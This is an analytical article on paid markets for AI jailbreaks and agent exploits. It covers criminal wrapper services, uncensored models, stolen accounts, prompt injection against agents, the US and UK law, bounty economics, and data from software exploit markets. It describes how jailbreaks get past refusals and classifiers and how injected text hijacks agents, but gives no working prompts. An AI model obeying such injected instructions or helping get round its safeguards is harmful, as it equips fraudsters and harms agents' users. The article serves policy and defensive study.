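# Commercial markets in AI jailbreaks and agent exploits, and their effect on safety

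## What is bought and sold, and by whom

AI companies build safeguards into their models to make them refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud. Ways around these safeguards are traded both criminally and legally. Criminal sellers on underground forums, the messaging service Telegram and sometimes the open web offer ready-made prompts, chatbots with no stated limits, and other people's accounts. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, traces one long-lived product to mid-2023. In the legal trade, AI companies and contest organisers pay researchers who find a way past a safeguard and report it in confidence. Both trades involve much the same knowledge, and people disagree about whether the payments bring flaws to those who can fix them or help people commit crimes they could not have committed before.

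### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A commercial model usually has several safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the main ones in its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Separate, smaller AI systems called safety classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block what looks harmful. The company also reviews past use for patterns of abuse.

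A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unblock only one forbidden task. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic also speaks of minor jailbreaks, which exist because the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore get only a harmless answer.

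What counts as a jailbreak is disputed. When an AI researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one. According to the company, the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing despite its own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, while the separate classifiers stayed in place. An advertisement for a "working jailbreak" could mean one that gets past only the model's refusals or one that also gets past the classifiers, and the difference greatly affects what a buyer can do with it.

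Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lack much of this protection. The developer can't monitor how a model is used or withdraw it, and whoever runs it can leave out the classifiers. Further training can also remove the model's refusals, producing an uncensored model that users don't need to jailbreak.

### Agents, and the older trade in software flaws

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a code editor. This exposes it to another attack, prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that sorts its owner's email may obey an instruction in a stranger's message. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to developers joining their own instructions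 and untrusted text into one prompt, when current language models enforce no security boundary between the two.

The US standards institute, NIST, uses "agent hijacking" for an attack of this kind that makes an agent take harmful actions. "Agent exploit" is a slightly wider term for any technique that makes someone else's agent act against its owner, whether by prompt injection or through a flaw in the surrounding software. In a January notice asking the public for advice on securing agents, NIST (2026) likewise put hijacking next to "backdoor attacks, and other exploits".

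An exploit of an agent is different from an agent sold for attacking others, though the two are easy to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the security of agents separately from the risk that criminals will use agents to mount attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a commercial tool for breaking into computer systems, which its builder based on jailbroken Claude models. The buyer of that tool wants the agent to work as advertised, and the victim may be anyone. With an agent exploit, the victim is the agent's own user, and the agent's maker is usually the one who can fix the fault.

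The rest of the vocabulary comes from the older trade in software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. An exploit broker is a firm that buys exploits from the people who find them and resells them, mostly to governments. A bug bounty is a reward that a maker pays, directly or through an intermediary, to someone who reports a flaw in confidence. These terms fit jailbreaks only loosely. Anthropic says that developers can find and patch software flaws more easily than jailbreaks, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks. A patch for one jailbreak may leave a close variant working, so calling a jailbreak "fixed" means less than calling an ordinary software flaw fixed.

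### The goods

| Goods | Usual sellers | Usual buyers | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and templates that jailbreak a named model | Forum members, singly or in packs | People who already have access to that model | Breach of the provider's terms; disputed whether use is hacking in the US; supply can be an offence in the UK if the seller believes crime is likely |
| Wrappers: products that pass requests to another company's model, usually with a hidden jailbreak added | Subscription services on forums, Telegram and the open web | Fraudsters and beginners who want something ready to use | As for prompts; plainly worse for the seller if stolen accounts lie behind the product |
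| Uncensored models | Hobbyists who give them away; services that host them for a fee | People who want privacy, or no refusals | Altering the model is probably not hacking; licence terms are hard to enforce |
| Resold or stolen access | Account resellers, thieves of passwords and keys | Criminals; bargain hunters | Use of stolen credentials is unauthorised access; resale of a paid account usually breaks the contract |
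| Agent exploits | Independent researchers, criminals | Makers of agents; criminals; potentially brokers and governments | Use against someone else's system without permission is a crime; a report to the maker is lawful within a programme's rules |
| Confidential reports of jailbreaks and exploits | Security researchers, contest entrants | AI companies, contest organisers | Lawful within the programme's rules; testing outside them may breach the terms of use |

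The rows overlap in practice. A wrapper may run on a stolen key and a bought prompt, and a single sale may involve a chain of several parties. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes one such chain, which resold access to AI services, including Microsoft's own. "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them, often in several tiers of service and payment, and "users" made the forbidden material, much of it sexual images of celebrities.

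Buyers of wrappers pay mostly for convenience. Rapid7 found sellers offering subscriptions, private support channels and promises of reduced logging, all familiar from ordinary software. Some sellers operate openly. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot for cybercriminals that is indexed by Google and has a public page with five price tiers.

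Uncensored models compete with jailbreaks for the same customers. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports on one sold by subscription. But anyone with a suitable computer and some skill can run an uncensored model themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in crime, describes forum users who share instructions for running them at home as an alternative to the paid products. This free alternative limits what any seller can charge. It also makes it harder to establish what a purchase made possible, because the buyer might have been able to do the same thing with a free model.

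An account with looser restrictions can take the place of a jailbreak. Some AI companies run programmes that give such accounts to vetted security teams, because defenders need to do things that resemble attacks. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a survey by another security company, ReliaQuest, describes "access brokers" who offer accounts in these programmes. ReliaQuest could not fully verify that the accounts were real.

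### The law

US law is unsettled on whether people commit a crime by jailbreaking a model they may lawfully use. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal article, argues that a jailbreak is probably not hacking in this sense. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access does not exceed it merely by breaking the rules of use, and a jailbreak prompt does not bypass a password. The article takes the same view of retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals, since the developer has already given users the whole model.

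Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same judgment. The Court asked whether a gate was up or down. Kilovaty argues that a content restriction is a gate made of code, so someone who deliberately gets round it has entered without authorisation. (Kilovaty calls this "prompt injection", though the examples are jailbreaks.) Kilovaty concedes that the law may require a real barrier rather than a "speed bump", and that it is hard to say which a model's restrictions are. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* seems to have the better case on trained refusals, because ordinary users sometimes get past them by accident. A separate classifier on the company's own servers looks more like a gate.

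Copyright law gives the companies little help. The US Copyright Office holds that bypassing guardrails is not the kind of circumvention the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids, so the companies have to rely on contracts. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, but the terms do not bind someone who never agreed to them, such as a person who got a model's parameters from a friend.

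Legal cases are much easier when they involve theft. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and later named four of them. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that the company relied on the anti-hacking statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trademark and racketeering law, and two claims under Virginia law. Microsoft alleged that the defendants used stolen keys to gain access, which fits the anti-hacking statute whatever a court might think of jailbreaks. Microsoft also said it was preparing criminal referrals.

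English law can punish the supplier of a hacking tool as well as the person who uses it to break in. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone who makes, supplies or obtains an article for use in computer crime faces up to two years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and what thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Prosecutors should therefore treat circulation to a closed list of vetted security professionals differently from an open post. The supplier must believe that criminal use is likely; suspicion is not enough, and possession alone is not an offence under the section. Making or supplying articles for use in fraud carries up to ten years. An article can be a program or data, so a pack of prompts could in principle count as one.

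### Two hypotheses

If payment speeds up defence, developers should learn of flaws before attackers do, and fix them sooner than they would have without it. Finding new jailbreaks should also take more hours or higher fees over time, because the easy ones will be gone.

If selling jailbreaks and agent exploits widens misuse, we would expect buyers to commit crimes they could not otherwise have committed. The extra ability a tool gives an attacker is usually called uplift. Sales figures do not measure it. A fraudster gains very little by paying for a phishing email that a free chatbot would have written. But if a beginner uses a tool to complete an attack that was previously out of reach, the uplift is large, even if hardly anyone else bought the product.

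Both hypotheses can be true, because they mostly concern different goods. A reward may speed up a fix in the same week that a wrapper equips a new offender. The hypotheses conflict directly when a seller could offer the same finding to either kind of buyer, or when a public contest teaches techniques to people who later sell them. The first hypothesis barely applies to uncensored models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

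Bounties and forum prices are ambiguous evidence of how these markets affect safety. A company may raise its bounty because jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because it has more money and more to lose. A low price on a forum may mean that jailbreaks are plentiful, or that buyers have stopped trusting the sellers. Better evidence comes from comparing when a maker learned of a technique with when criminals first used it, or what similar people achieve with and without a product.

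No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Economic theory can show under what conditions a reward draws findings away from criminals, but not whether those conditions hold. The long trade in software exploits provides real prices and real patches, but software flaws behave differently from jailbreaks. Researchers who measure forums can count offers and complaints, but they rarely see completed sales and almost never see what a buyer did next. Testing a product shows what it can do when a tester uses it, which may not be how criminals use it. Audits of resold access can reveal which model produces the responses, but not who is sending the requests or why. Incident records from AI companies and the police concern actual offenders, but only those who were caught, and they seldom show whether the offender could have committed the crime without AI. Paid contests and bounties measure how much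 effort a jailbreak takes under set rules, among people who chose to enter. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after a jailbreak report reached the US government, is a single detailed example of what disclosure can lead to.

Most people who describe this market also earn money from it. Underground sellers exaggerate. The Russian business daily Kommersant reports in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) that ordinary models are sold as "hacker AI" with invented features. Security vendors, including Rapid7 and ReliaQuest, profit from alarm because they sell protection against the threats they report, although it counts in these two companies' favour that they warn readers about hype in the market. AI companies, by contrast, are tempted to describe their safeguards as strong and jailbreaks as minor. A claim deserves more weight when it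 goes against the interests of the person or company making it, or when someone with nothing to sell has checked it.

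## What economic theory predicts

### Why attack knowledge sells badly

Jailbreaks are awkward to trade because a buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, and has little reason to pay after seeing it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Someone selling a single prompt can show little except a recording of the result, which is easy to fake.

When buyers can't judge quality, bad goods can drive out good ones. Suppose half the prompts on a forum work and are worth $100 each to a buyer, while the other half are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If finding a working prompt takes $60 of effort, the people who find them stop selling, only duds remain, and the price falls to zero. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Legal trades have this problem too. According to the security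 newsletter tl;dr sec, Haroon Meer applied the idea in 2012 to penetration testing, in which companies hire outsiders to attack their systems.

Copying also complicates the trade, because a buyer can pass a prompt on or resell it. The seller can also sell it many times. Downing (2021), in slides on the pricing of exploits, notes that selling an exploit repeatedly is possible on the black market but not in bug bounty programmes. But each extra user makes the provider more likely to notice the technique and block it, which may suddenly make it worthless. Böhme's 2005 talk *Vulnerability markets* described the market for information about software flaws as "neither structured nor liquid".

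Traders have ways to reduce these risks. HITB's *The Bazaar, the Maharaja’s Ultimatum, and the Shadow of the Future*, a summary of a conference talk on zero-days, lists escrow agents, reputation scores, and the threat to publish a flaw if the buyer cheats. Each has a weakness when used to sell jailbreaks. An escrow agent who tests a prompt on a company's servers also shows it to the company. A seller with a long reputation under one name is easier for the police to follow. The threat of publication deters only buyers who need the technique to stay secret.

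A wrapper service avoids much of the problem because the buyer can't easily copy the hidden prompt and can judge the product by using it for a month. Theory therefore predicts that criminals will mostly pay for services, and that single prompts will be cheap, free or fraudulent. A bounty also helps, because the AI company can test a submission on its own systems and risks its public reputation if it cheats the finder.

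### Prices as a measure of security

The price of a product's flaws might show how secure the product is. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for any flaw, fixes every flaw it learns of, and eventually stops receiving reports. Schechter infers that breaking the product now costs at least $10,000. If someone sells the company a flaw in a rival's product for $2,000, breaking the rival's product costs at most $2,000, since a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price.

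To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a low reward and raise it until someone claims it. A tester who has found a flaw would like to wait for a higher reward, but someone else may report the flaw first. The tester therefore has to claim the reward before it rises enough to cover the next person's cost of finding the flaw.

All this assumes that finders sell to whoever pays most. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analysed Schechter's scheme as an auction and found other weaknesses. Testers must learn a product before they can find flaws in it, so a low starting reward may attract too few of them. The company also pays for reports that volunteers used to send for free. More seriously, a finder can collect the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals, truthfully advertising it as reported but not yet fixed. Because the reward also attracts more searchers, it could make the product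 less secure for a time. Ozment suggests that the company withhold part of the reward if attacks appear before the fix. This deters only finders who would lose more than they would earn from resale.

Other kinds of market could provide a price too. Böhme, in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006), compared bounties, brokers, cyber-insurance and "exploit derivatives". An exploit derivative is a contract that pays out if a specified kind of security failure happens by a set date. Its price reflects how likely traders think the failure is, and they can trade the contract without anyone handing over an attack.

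Schechter's measure works poorly for jailbreaks. An unclaimed reward sets a lower bound on the cost of breaking a system only if the company has fixed every flaw it knows of. If a small variation on a blocked jailbreak still works, breaking the system costs only as much as making the variation, however large the unclaimed reward. The company's rules may also exclude variations from the reward, in which case the absence of claims is weak evidence that the system is hard to break.

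### When a market leaves users worse off

Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether society gains when a private firm starts buying flaws. In their model, a product contains one flaw, and an honest finder and a hacker race to discover it. Either may find it by chance, and each can improve the odds through effort, though each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. A monopoly middleman, representing firms such as iDefense, pays the honest finder for a report and charges subscribers for a warning. They compared this arrangement with the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which paid finders nothing and warned everyone for free.

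In one economic model, a higher reward makes the honest finder work harder, so the hacker is less likely to find the flaw first and less willing to search. This is one way paying for flaws could speed up defence, even if no criminal changes sides.

But the middleman's interests differ from the public's. Under the distribution of losses that Kannan and Telang assume, the middleman profits most by setting a fee that only a third of users pay. It also gains by leaking the flaw once its subscribers are safe, because attacks on everyone else make its warnings more valuable. When it leaks, users do worse than they would under CERT, except in a small range of cases. This can be true even if no volunteer ever reports anything to CERT, which would make CERT effectively no help.

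If the middleman can't leak, the market does better than CERT as long as volunteers rarely find flaws, but CERT does better again once they find enough. The best arrangement in the model is for a public body to pay finders and warn everyone for free, although the ideal payment falls to zero if volunteers find enough flaws.

The result about leaking assumes that there is no penalty for it, and Kannan and Telang note that middlemen had no legal liability at the time. A firm that feared lawsuits or damage to its reputation would be less likely to leak. The model also assumes that the honest finder never sells to criminals and that the hacker never sells at all, which matters more for jailbreaks. It therefore can't show whether a reward would win over someone who is also tempted to misuse a flaw or sell it to criminals.

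An AI company that pays for jailbreaks of its own model is most like the public body that pays, because its fixes protect the public without requiring a subscription. A security firm that bought jailbreaks and sold early warnings about them would be more like the middleman.

### Disclosure, and whether finding flaws helps

Someone who reports a flaw often gives the maker a fixed time to repair it before publishing the details. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long this period should be. A public-spirited planner sets the period, and the maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its users' losses, so it usually patches later than would be best for society. The planner should therefore set a shorter period than the maker would like. A longer period also doesn't always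 produce a better patch. But publishing the details before the patch is released exposes users to attack, which limits how short the period should be.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), raised a more basic doubt. Publishing a flaw along with its patch tells every attacker about it, while many users take months to install the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again. Let p be the chance that an attacker does, let A be the damage done while only a few attackers know of it, and let B be the damage after everyone knows. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

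p(A + B) > B.

If A were a quarter of B, say, then p would have to be above 80%.

Rescorla used a public database of flaws to estimate p, the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw as a researcher. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they would find fewer as it aged. Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999. Even with data that exaggerated the decline, the number of remaining flaws took about two and a half years to halve, and the evidence was also consistent with no decline. If the supply is practically endless, p is very low.

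Rescorla assumed that researchers find flaws in random order. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Simon (2004) objected that in practice people tend to find the same ones. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery needed more study. Ozment argued that even if flaws are scattered at random, testers who use the same methods will find them in a similar order. Ozment's point seems likely to apply to jailbreaks, because people who look for them read the same examples and start by varying what worked before.

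Rescorla's conclusion also applied only to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. Rescorla thought that research into new kinds of flaw, or into automatic ways of finding flaws, might well be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the first report of a new universal jailbreak could be valuable even if another variation on an old one was not.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* later reached a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing, and a hacker decides whether to search for a zero-day. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort. Such a hacker would probably have found the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret would have protected few people.

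### A worked example

The value of buying a flaw depends heavily on how soon attackers would have found it. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a flaw would last L months if nobody reported it, and that attackers find it independently at a constant rate of r a month. The chance that they still haven't found it after t months is e^(−rt). Adding this up over the flaw's life gives the average time for which they don't have it, (1 − e^(−rL))/r. They can use it for the rest of its life, so buying and fixing it at once averts, on average,

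L − (1 − e^(−rL))/r

months of attacker use. The last column below shows the opposite case, in which the flaw reaches attackers at once and nobody fixes it early. It counts only the months that attackers gain beyond those they would have had anyway.

| Life of the flaw (L) | Rate at which attackers find it (r) | Attacker use averted by buying and fixing it | Attacker use added by a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
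| 12 months | 0.05 a month | 3.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 a month | 10.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 0.25 months | 0.5 a month | 0.015 months (half a day) | 0.235 months (a week) |

A purchase does more than three times as much good at the higher rate of discovery if the flaw lasts a year, but it achieves almost nothing if the flaw would disappear within about a week anyway.

The example so far assumes a perfect fix. If the fix stops only half of the attackers' use, because variations still work, the benefit for a year-long flaw falls to 1.5 months at the low rate and 5.0 months at the high rate.

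Attackers may also have substitutes. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, observes that a ransomware criminal wants access to a system and doesn't care whether it comes from a stolen password, an old flaw or a zero-day. Similarly, a fraudster who loses one jailbreak may turn to another or to an uncensored model. If attackers could do equally well with a substitute three-quarters of the time, the benefits would shrink to about 0.4 and 1.25 months.

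The reward can do harm by attracting extra searchers, some of whom sell what they find to criminals. At the low rate of discovery, with the half-effective fix, one such leak cancels the benefit of about six purchases. At the high rate, two and a half leaks cancel the benefit of one purchase. Substitutes don't change these ratios, because they reduce the harm of a leak and the benefit of a purchase in the same proportion.

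A bounty is riskier when attackers would be unlikely to find the flaw soon on their own. The rate at which attackers find the same flaw, r, has to be measured and could change. If AI makes searching easier for everyone, r should rise, and buying a flaw quickly will be worth more if it would otherwise go unfixed.

Rewarding better tools for finding flaws may, however, be a better use of the money than paying for individual flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market that the company built with researchers from MIT and Harvard. They found that bounties help, especially for less mature software, but that rewarding tools reduces attackers' stockpiles more efficiently. HackerOne runs bounty programmes, so it had no obvious reason to favour this result. The argument for tools could be even stronger for jailbreaks, because a tool that generates variations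 of a reported prompt can test whether a fix blocks more than that prompt.

### The finder's choice

Someone who finds a working technique can report it for a bounty, sell it to a broker, sell it to criminals, or use it. A simple way to compare the three sales is to write down what each is worth to the finder:

- **Bounty:** aB + R, where B is the reward, a is the chance that the company accepts the report, and R is the value of the reputation gained.
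- **Broker:** sK − m, where K is the price, s is the chance that the sale goes through, and m is the cost of keeping the technique working.
- **Criminals:** cnP − qF, where n is the number of copies sold, P is the price of each, c is the chance of being paid, q is the chance of being caught, and F is what being caught would cost.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bounty is $5,000, the chance of acceptance is 60%, and the reputation is worth $1,000. Reporting is worth $4,000. The finder could sell 40 copies to criminals at $100 each, with an even chance of being paid, for an expected $2,000. If there is also a 2% chance of a punishment that the finder would pay $50,000 to avoid, selling to criminals is worth only $1,000. This finder would report for almost any bounty, so raising the bounty would mostly increase the company's costs.

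A finder who is beyond the reach of the police and doesn't need a public reputation will still report if reporting is worth $3,000 and a criminal sale is worth $2,000. But if the company accepts only 30% of reports, because it calls the others duplicates or out of scope, reporting is worth $1,500 and the finder sells to criminals. The company could win this person back by doubling the reward or accepting twice as many valid reports. Acceptance rates are important for jailbreaks because a finder and a company can easily disagree about whether one is new, serious or even a jailbreak at all.

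Finders also care about what happens to their discoveries. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) describes the security company Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which pays less than some other buyers but always tells the manufacturer. A government may pay far more, but the seller doesn't know how it will use the exploit. Reputation can be a large part of the reward, and Ozment recommends that companies credit finders publicly, under a pseudonym if the finder prefers. Some bounty programmes forbid finders to publish their work, which removes much of the reputational reward.

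Legal risk mostly favours bounties, because illegality makes criminal sales slower and more dangerous. But the threat of prosecution can also deter honest finders who aren't sure that a programme's rules protect them. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (2024) compares bounties with government purchase and with more testing during development, on criteria such as attractiveness, legality and trust, and ranks bounties first. The ranking is a qualitative judgment and isn't based on measurements of what finders chose.

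Brokers seem likely to take little interest in jailbreaks. According to Ellis, government buyers pay the highest prices, but they want exclusive use and continued maintenance, and sales to them are slow. The seller of a jailbreak can hardly promise exclusivity, maintenance, or even that the jailbreak will still work when the sale closes, because the AI company may change its safeguards at any moment and other people may already know the technique. A government can also run an uncensored model on its own computers instead of buying a jailbreak. An exploit that takes over a target's AI agent would suit brokers better, since it gives the buyer access that a model of its own can't provide.

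Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the company, collect the bounty, and still sell copies to other buyers until the fix arrives. A faster fix helps prevent this because it leaves less time to sell, but a larger bounty doesn't help unless the company can withhold part of it.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Rescorla's argument against disclosure is weakest for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The argument relied on users being slow to install patches, which left many of them exposed to attacks after a flaw was published. An AI company can change a hosted model or its classifiers for every user at once. If it can fix a jailbreak before the details come out, B in Rescorla's inequality is close to zero, and almost any chance of rediscovery justifies telling the company. Rescorla saw that fixing flaws without disclosing them would change the calculation,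 but worried that attackers would study the patches to find the flaws. Attackers can't download a patch for a hosted model, although they can still probe the model to see what it has begun to refuse.

The quality of the fix is a bigger problem. An ordinary patch usually causes users little inconvenience, but blocking more variations of a jailbreak often means blocking more harmless requests too. The company has to decide how much inconvenience to customers it will accept for a fix. It is also hard to say what counts as one jailbreak, because techniques overlap. Rescorla could count software flaws and ask whether the supply was running out, but a fall in jailbreak reports may only mean that the company has started to group them differently.

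A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, whereas a software flaw usually affects one product or shared component. If one company buys a jailbreak and blocks it, criminals can still use it on another company's model. The public gains most if the first company warns the others, but then each company has a reason to let its rivals pay the bounties. Schechter anticipated this problem and proposed that trusted third parties keep competitors from learning about flaws that someone else had bought. That makes sense for comparing products, but the jailbreak would still work on the competitors' models.

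AI companies can see how people use their product, which makers of ordinary software often cannot. A criminal who sends a jailbreak to a hosted model is also sending it to the only company that can block it. If the company always spotted a new jailbreak within a week of its first criminal use, buying it in advance would prevent at most a week of use. Bounties should therefore do the most good for techniques that monitoring misses, such as those that criminals use rarely, spread across many stolen accounts, or disguise as ordinary work.

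Nearly all of this fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't control the copies people have downloaded. Buying a jailbreak doesn't prevent misuse of those copies, though it may help the developer build a more resistant successor. Open-weight models also limit how much harm a jailbreak of a hosted model can do, since it adds little to what a criminal could already do with the best uncensored model available. If open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, blocking a jailbreak will prevent less harm and leaking one will cause less.

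Agent exploits are closer to the flaws these economists had in mind. Some come from errors in the surrounding software, which the maker can patch. Prompt injection is harder to fix fully, but the agent's owner can often reduce the danger in the meantime by disconnecting a tool or requiring approval for each action. The victims are also customers of the maker, so they can complain or leave. The victim of a jailbreak, such as someone who receives a fraudulent email, often has no dealings with the AI company. In the model by Arora and colleagues, makers delay fixes because they bear only part of the harm, so without outside pressure we should expect them to fix jailbreaks more slowly than agent exploits that are about as hard to fix.

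## Evidence from the trade in software exploits

Economic models don't establish how soon attackers would find a flaw on their own, or how much harm follows once it is public. Researchers have tried to measure both for ordinary software, mostly with data from 2017 or earlier.

### Flaws that security firms buy

Some security firms buy software flaws from independent researchers and protect their own customers while the software's maker prepares a patch. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) names two such programmes, HP's Zero Day Initiative and Verisign's iDefense, which paid up to $10,000 and used the flaws they bought to write filters against attacks. About 10% of the flaws that became public between 2000 and 2007 came through these programmes.

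In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) used two years of security alerts to compare flaws disclosed through a market of this kind with other flaws. Attackers took longer to start exploiting the flaws disclosed through a market, and those flaws led to fewer alerts overall, but attackers were no less likely to exploit them. In the later journal version, however, Ransbotham and colleagues report that markets reduced the risk of exploitation as well as its spread and volume.

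The two versions may be consistent. If attackers start later, the risk in any given week is lower, even if they eventually attack just as many flaws. On either reading, the market mostly delayed attacks.

Kannan and Telang's model suggested that middlemen might leak the flaws they bought. Any leaks don't seem to have cancelled the benefit, because attacks on flaws sold through the market fell. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, because buyers choose which flaws to pay for. They may prefer flaws that are harder to exploit, which would make the market look better than it is, or flaws in popular software, which would make it look worse. Alerts also count only the attacks that a monitoring system recognises.

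### Prices and attacks on a criminal forum

For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a false identity to get into a Russian-language criminal market. Allodi then collected offers from July 2010 to April 2017 and checked whether the security company Symantec had seen each exploit in real attacks. The data cover 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, sold in 38 packages. Most packages were single exploits that the buyer had to adapt. Six were exploit kits, web servers that attack visitors' computers, which customers usually rented by the week or month.

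Sellers on this forum partly solved Arrow's information paradox by quoting the flaw's CVE number, a public identifier that let buyers check that the flaw was real and serious before paying for the code. In a random sample of posts, Allodi found signs of a sale for 7 of the 13 advertisements that cited a publicly known flaw. He found such signs for only one of the six others, and none for the single advertisement that offered a zero-day. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the theory that secrets are hard to sell to strangers.

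The forum also offered escrow, and its administrators punished cheats. They stopped one seller from charging $3,000 for an exploit on the grounds that it was about to become public.

A package cost between $100 and $8,000, and the median price of a single-exploit package was $3,000. The median rent for a kit was $400. Kit prices fell over the period, while prices for exploits sold with malware rose. Half of the new stand-alone exploits went on sale within 75 days of the flaw becoming public, and the delay across all new exploits shrank by about 30% a year.

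Cheaper exploits and those that forum members discussed more were more likely to turn up in attacks. In Allodi's fullest model, doubling the number of replies to an advertisement roughly doubled the odds that Symantec had seen the exploit in use, and doubling the price roughly halved them. This is some of the best evidence that a criminal market affects how many people suffer attacks, but it is a correlation, as Allodi says. Buyers may talk most about exploits that already work well, so the discussion may result from the attacks or from the exploits' quality. Symantec had seen 66 of the 78 exploits in this part of the analysis, so the result depends heavily on the 12 it hadn't.

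Allodi compares these prices with Google's bounties for flaws in its Chrome browser, most of which were $1,000 or less, and concludes that criminals paid about the same or somewhat more. But Google was paying for flaws it didn't know about, while the forum's sellers offered working code for flaws that were already public. A higher bounty could not have attracted these sellers, because the software's makers already knew about the flaws. The forum's customers were paying for the chance to attack people who hadn't yet installed a patch.

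### What happens when a secret flaw becomes public

Bilge and Dumitras worked at Symantec, which let them measure attacks before and after a flaw became public. They started from a list of publicly known flaws and identified malicious files that exploited each one. They then searched for those files in a log of the program files that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. If a malicious file appeared in the log before the flaw it exploited became public, someone had been using that flaw as a zero-day.

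They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. These figures are probably too low, since the log began only in 2008. Attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws each reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After a flaw became public, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Attackers also targeted flaws that had not been zero-days. Within 30 days of disclosure, they were exploiting 42% of the flaws in the study.

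The size of the jump is somewhat uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it. Their method also missed most of the zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed for the same years, including ones used against a few chosen organisations. Still, the change of measure is unlikely to explain a several-thousand-fold increase.

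If each attack did equal damage, Rescorla's inequality would justify disclosure that doubled attacks only if the chance of rediscovery exceeded two-thirds. An increase of 100,000 times would require near certainty. But attacks don't do equal damage. A spy who breaks into three carefully chosen companies may do more harm than a worm that bothers thousands of home users. Attackers were also already using these 18 flaws, so the chance of discovery was 100%, and keeping quiet would have left the victims exposed for longer.

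### How often two people find the same flaw

The two main studies of rediscovery, both from 2017, seem to disagree about how common it is.

For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 zero-day exploits held by a private group of exploit developers that they call BUSBY. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone else had since found the flaw and made it public. In a typical year, outsiders exposed about 5.7% of the stock. The figure was under 1% over a 90-day period and about 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

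In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a larger and more public dataset of more than 2,600 flaws, mainly from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The share of flaws with a second, independent discoverer was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original report.

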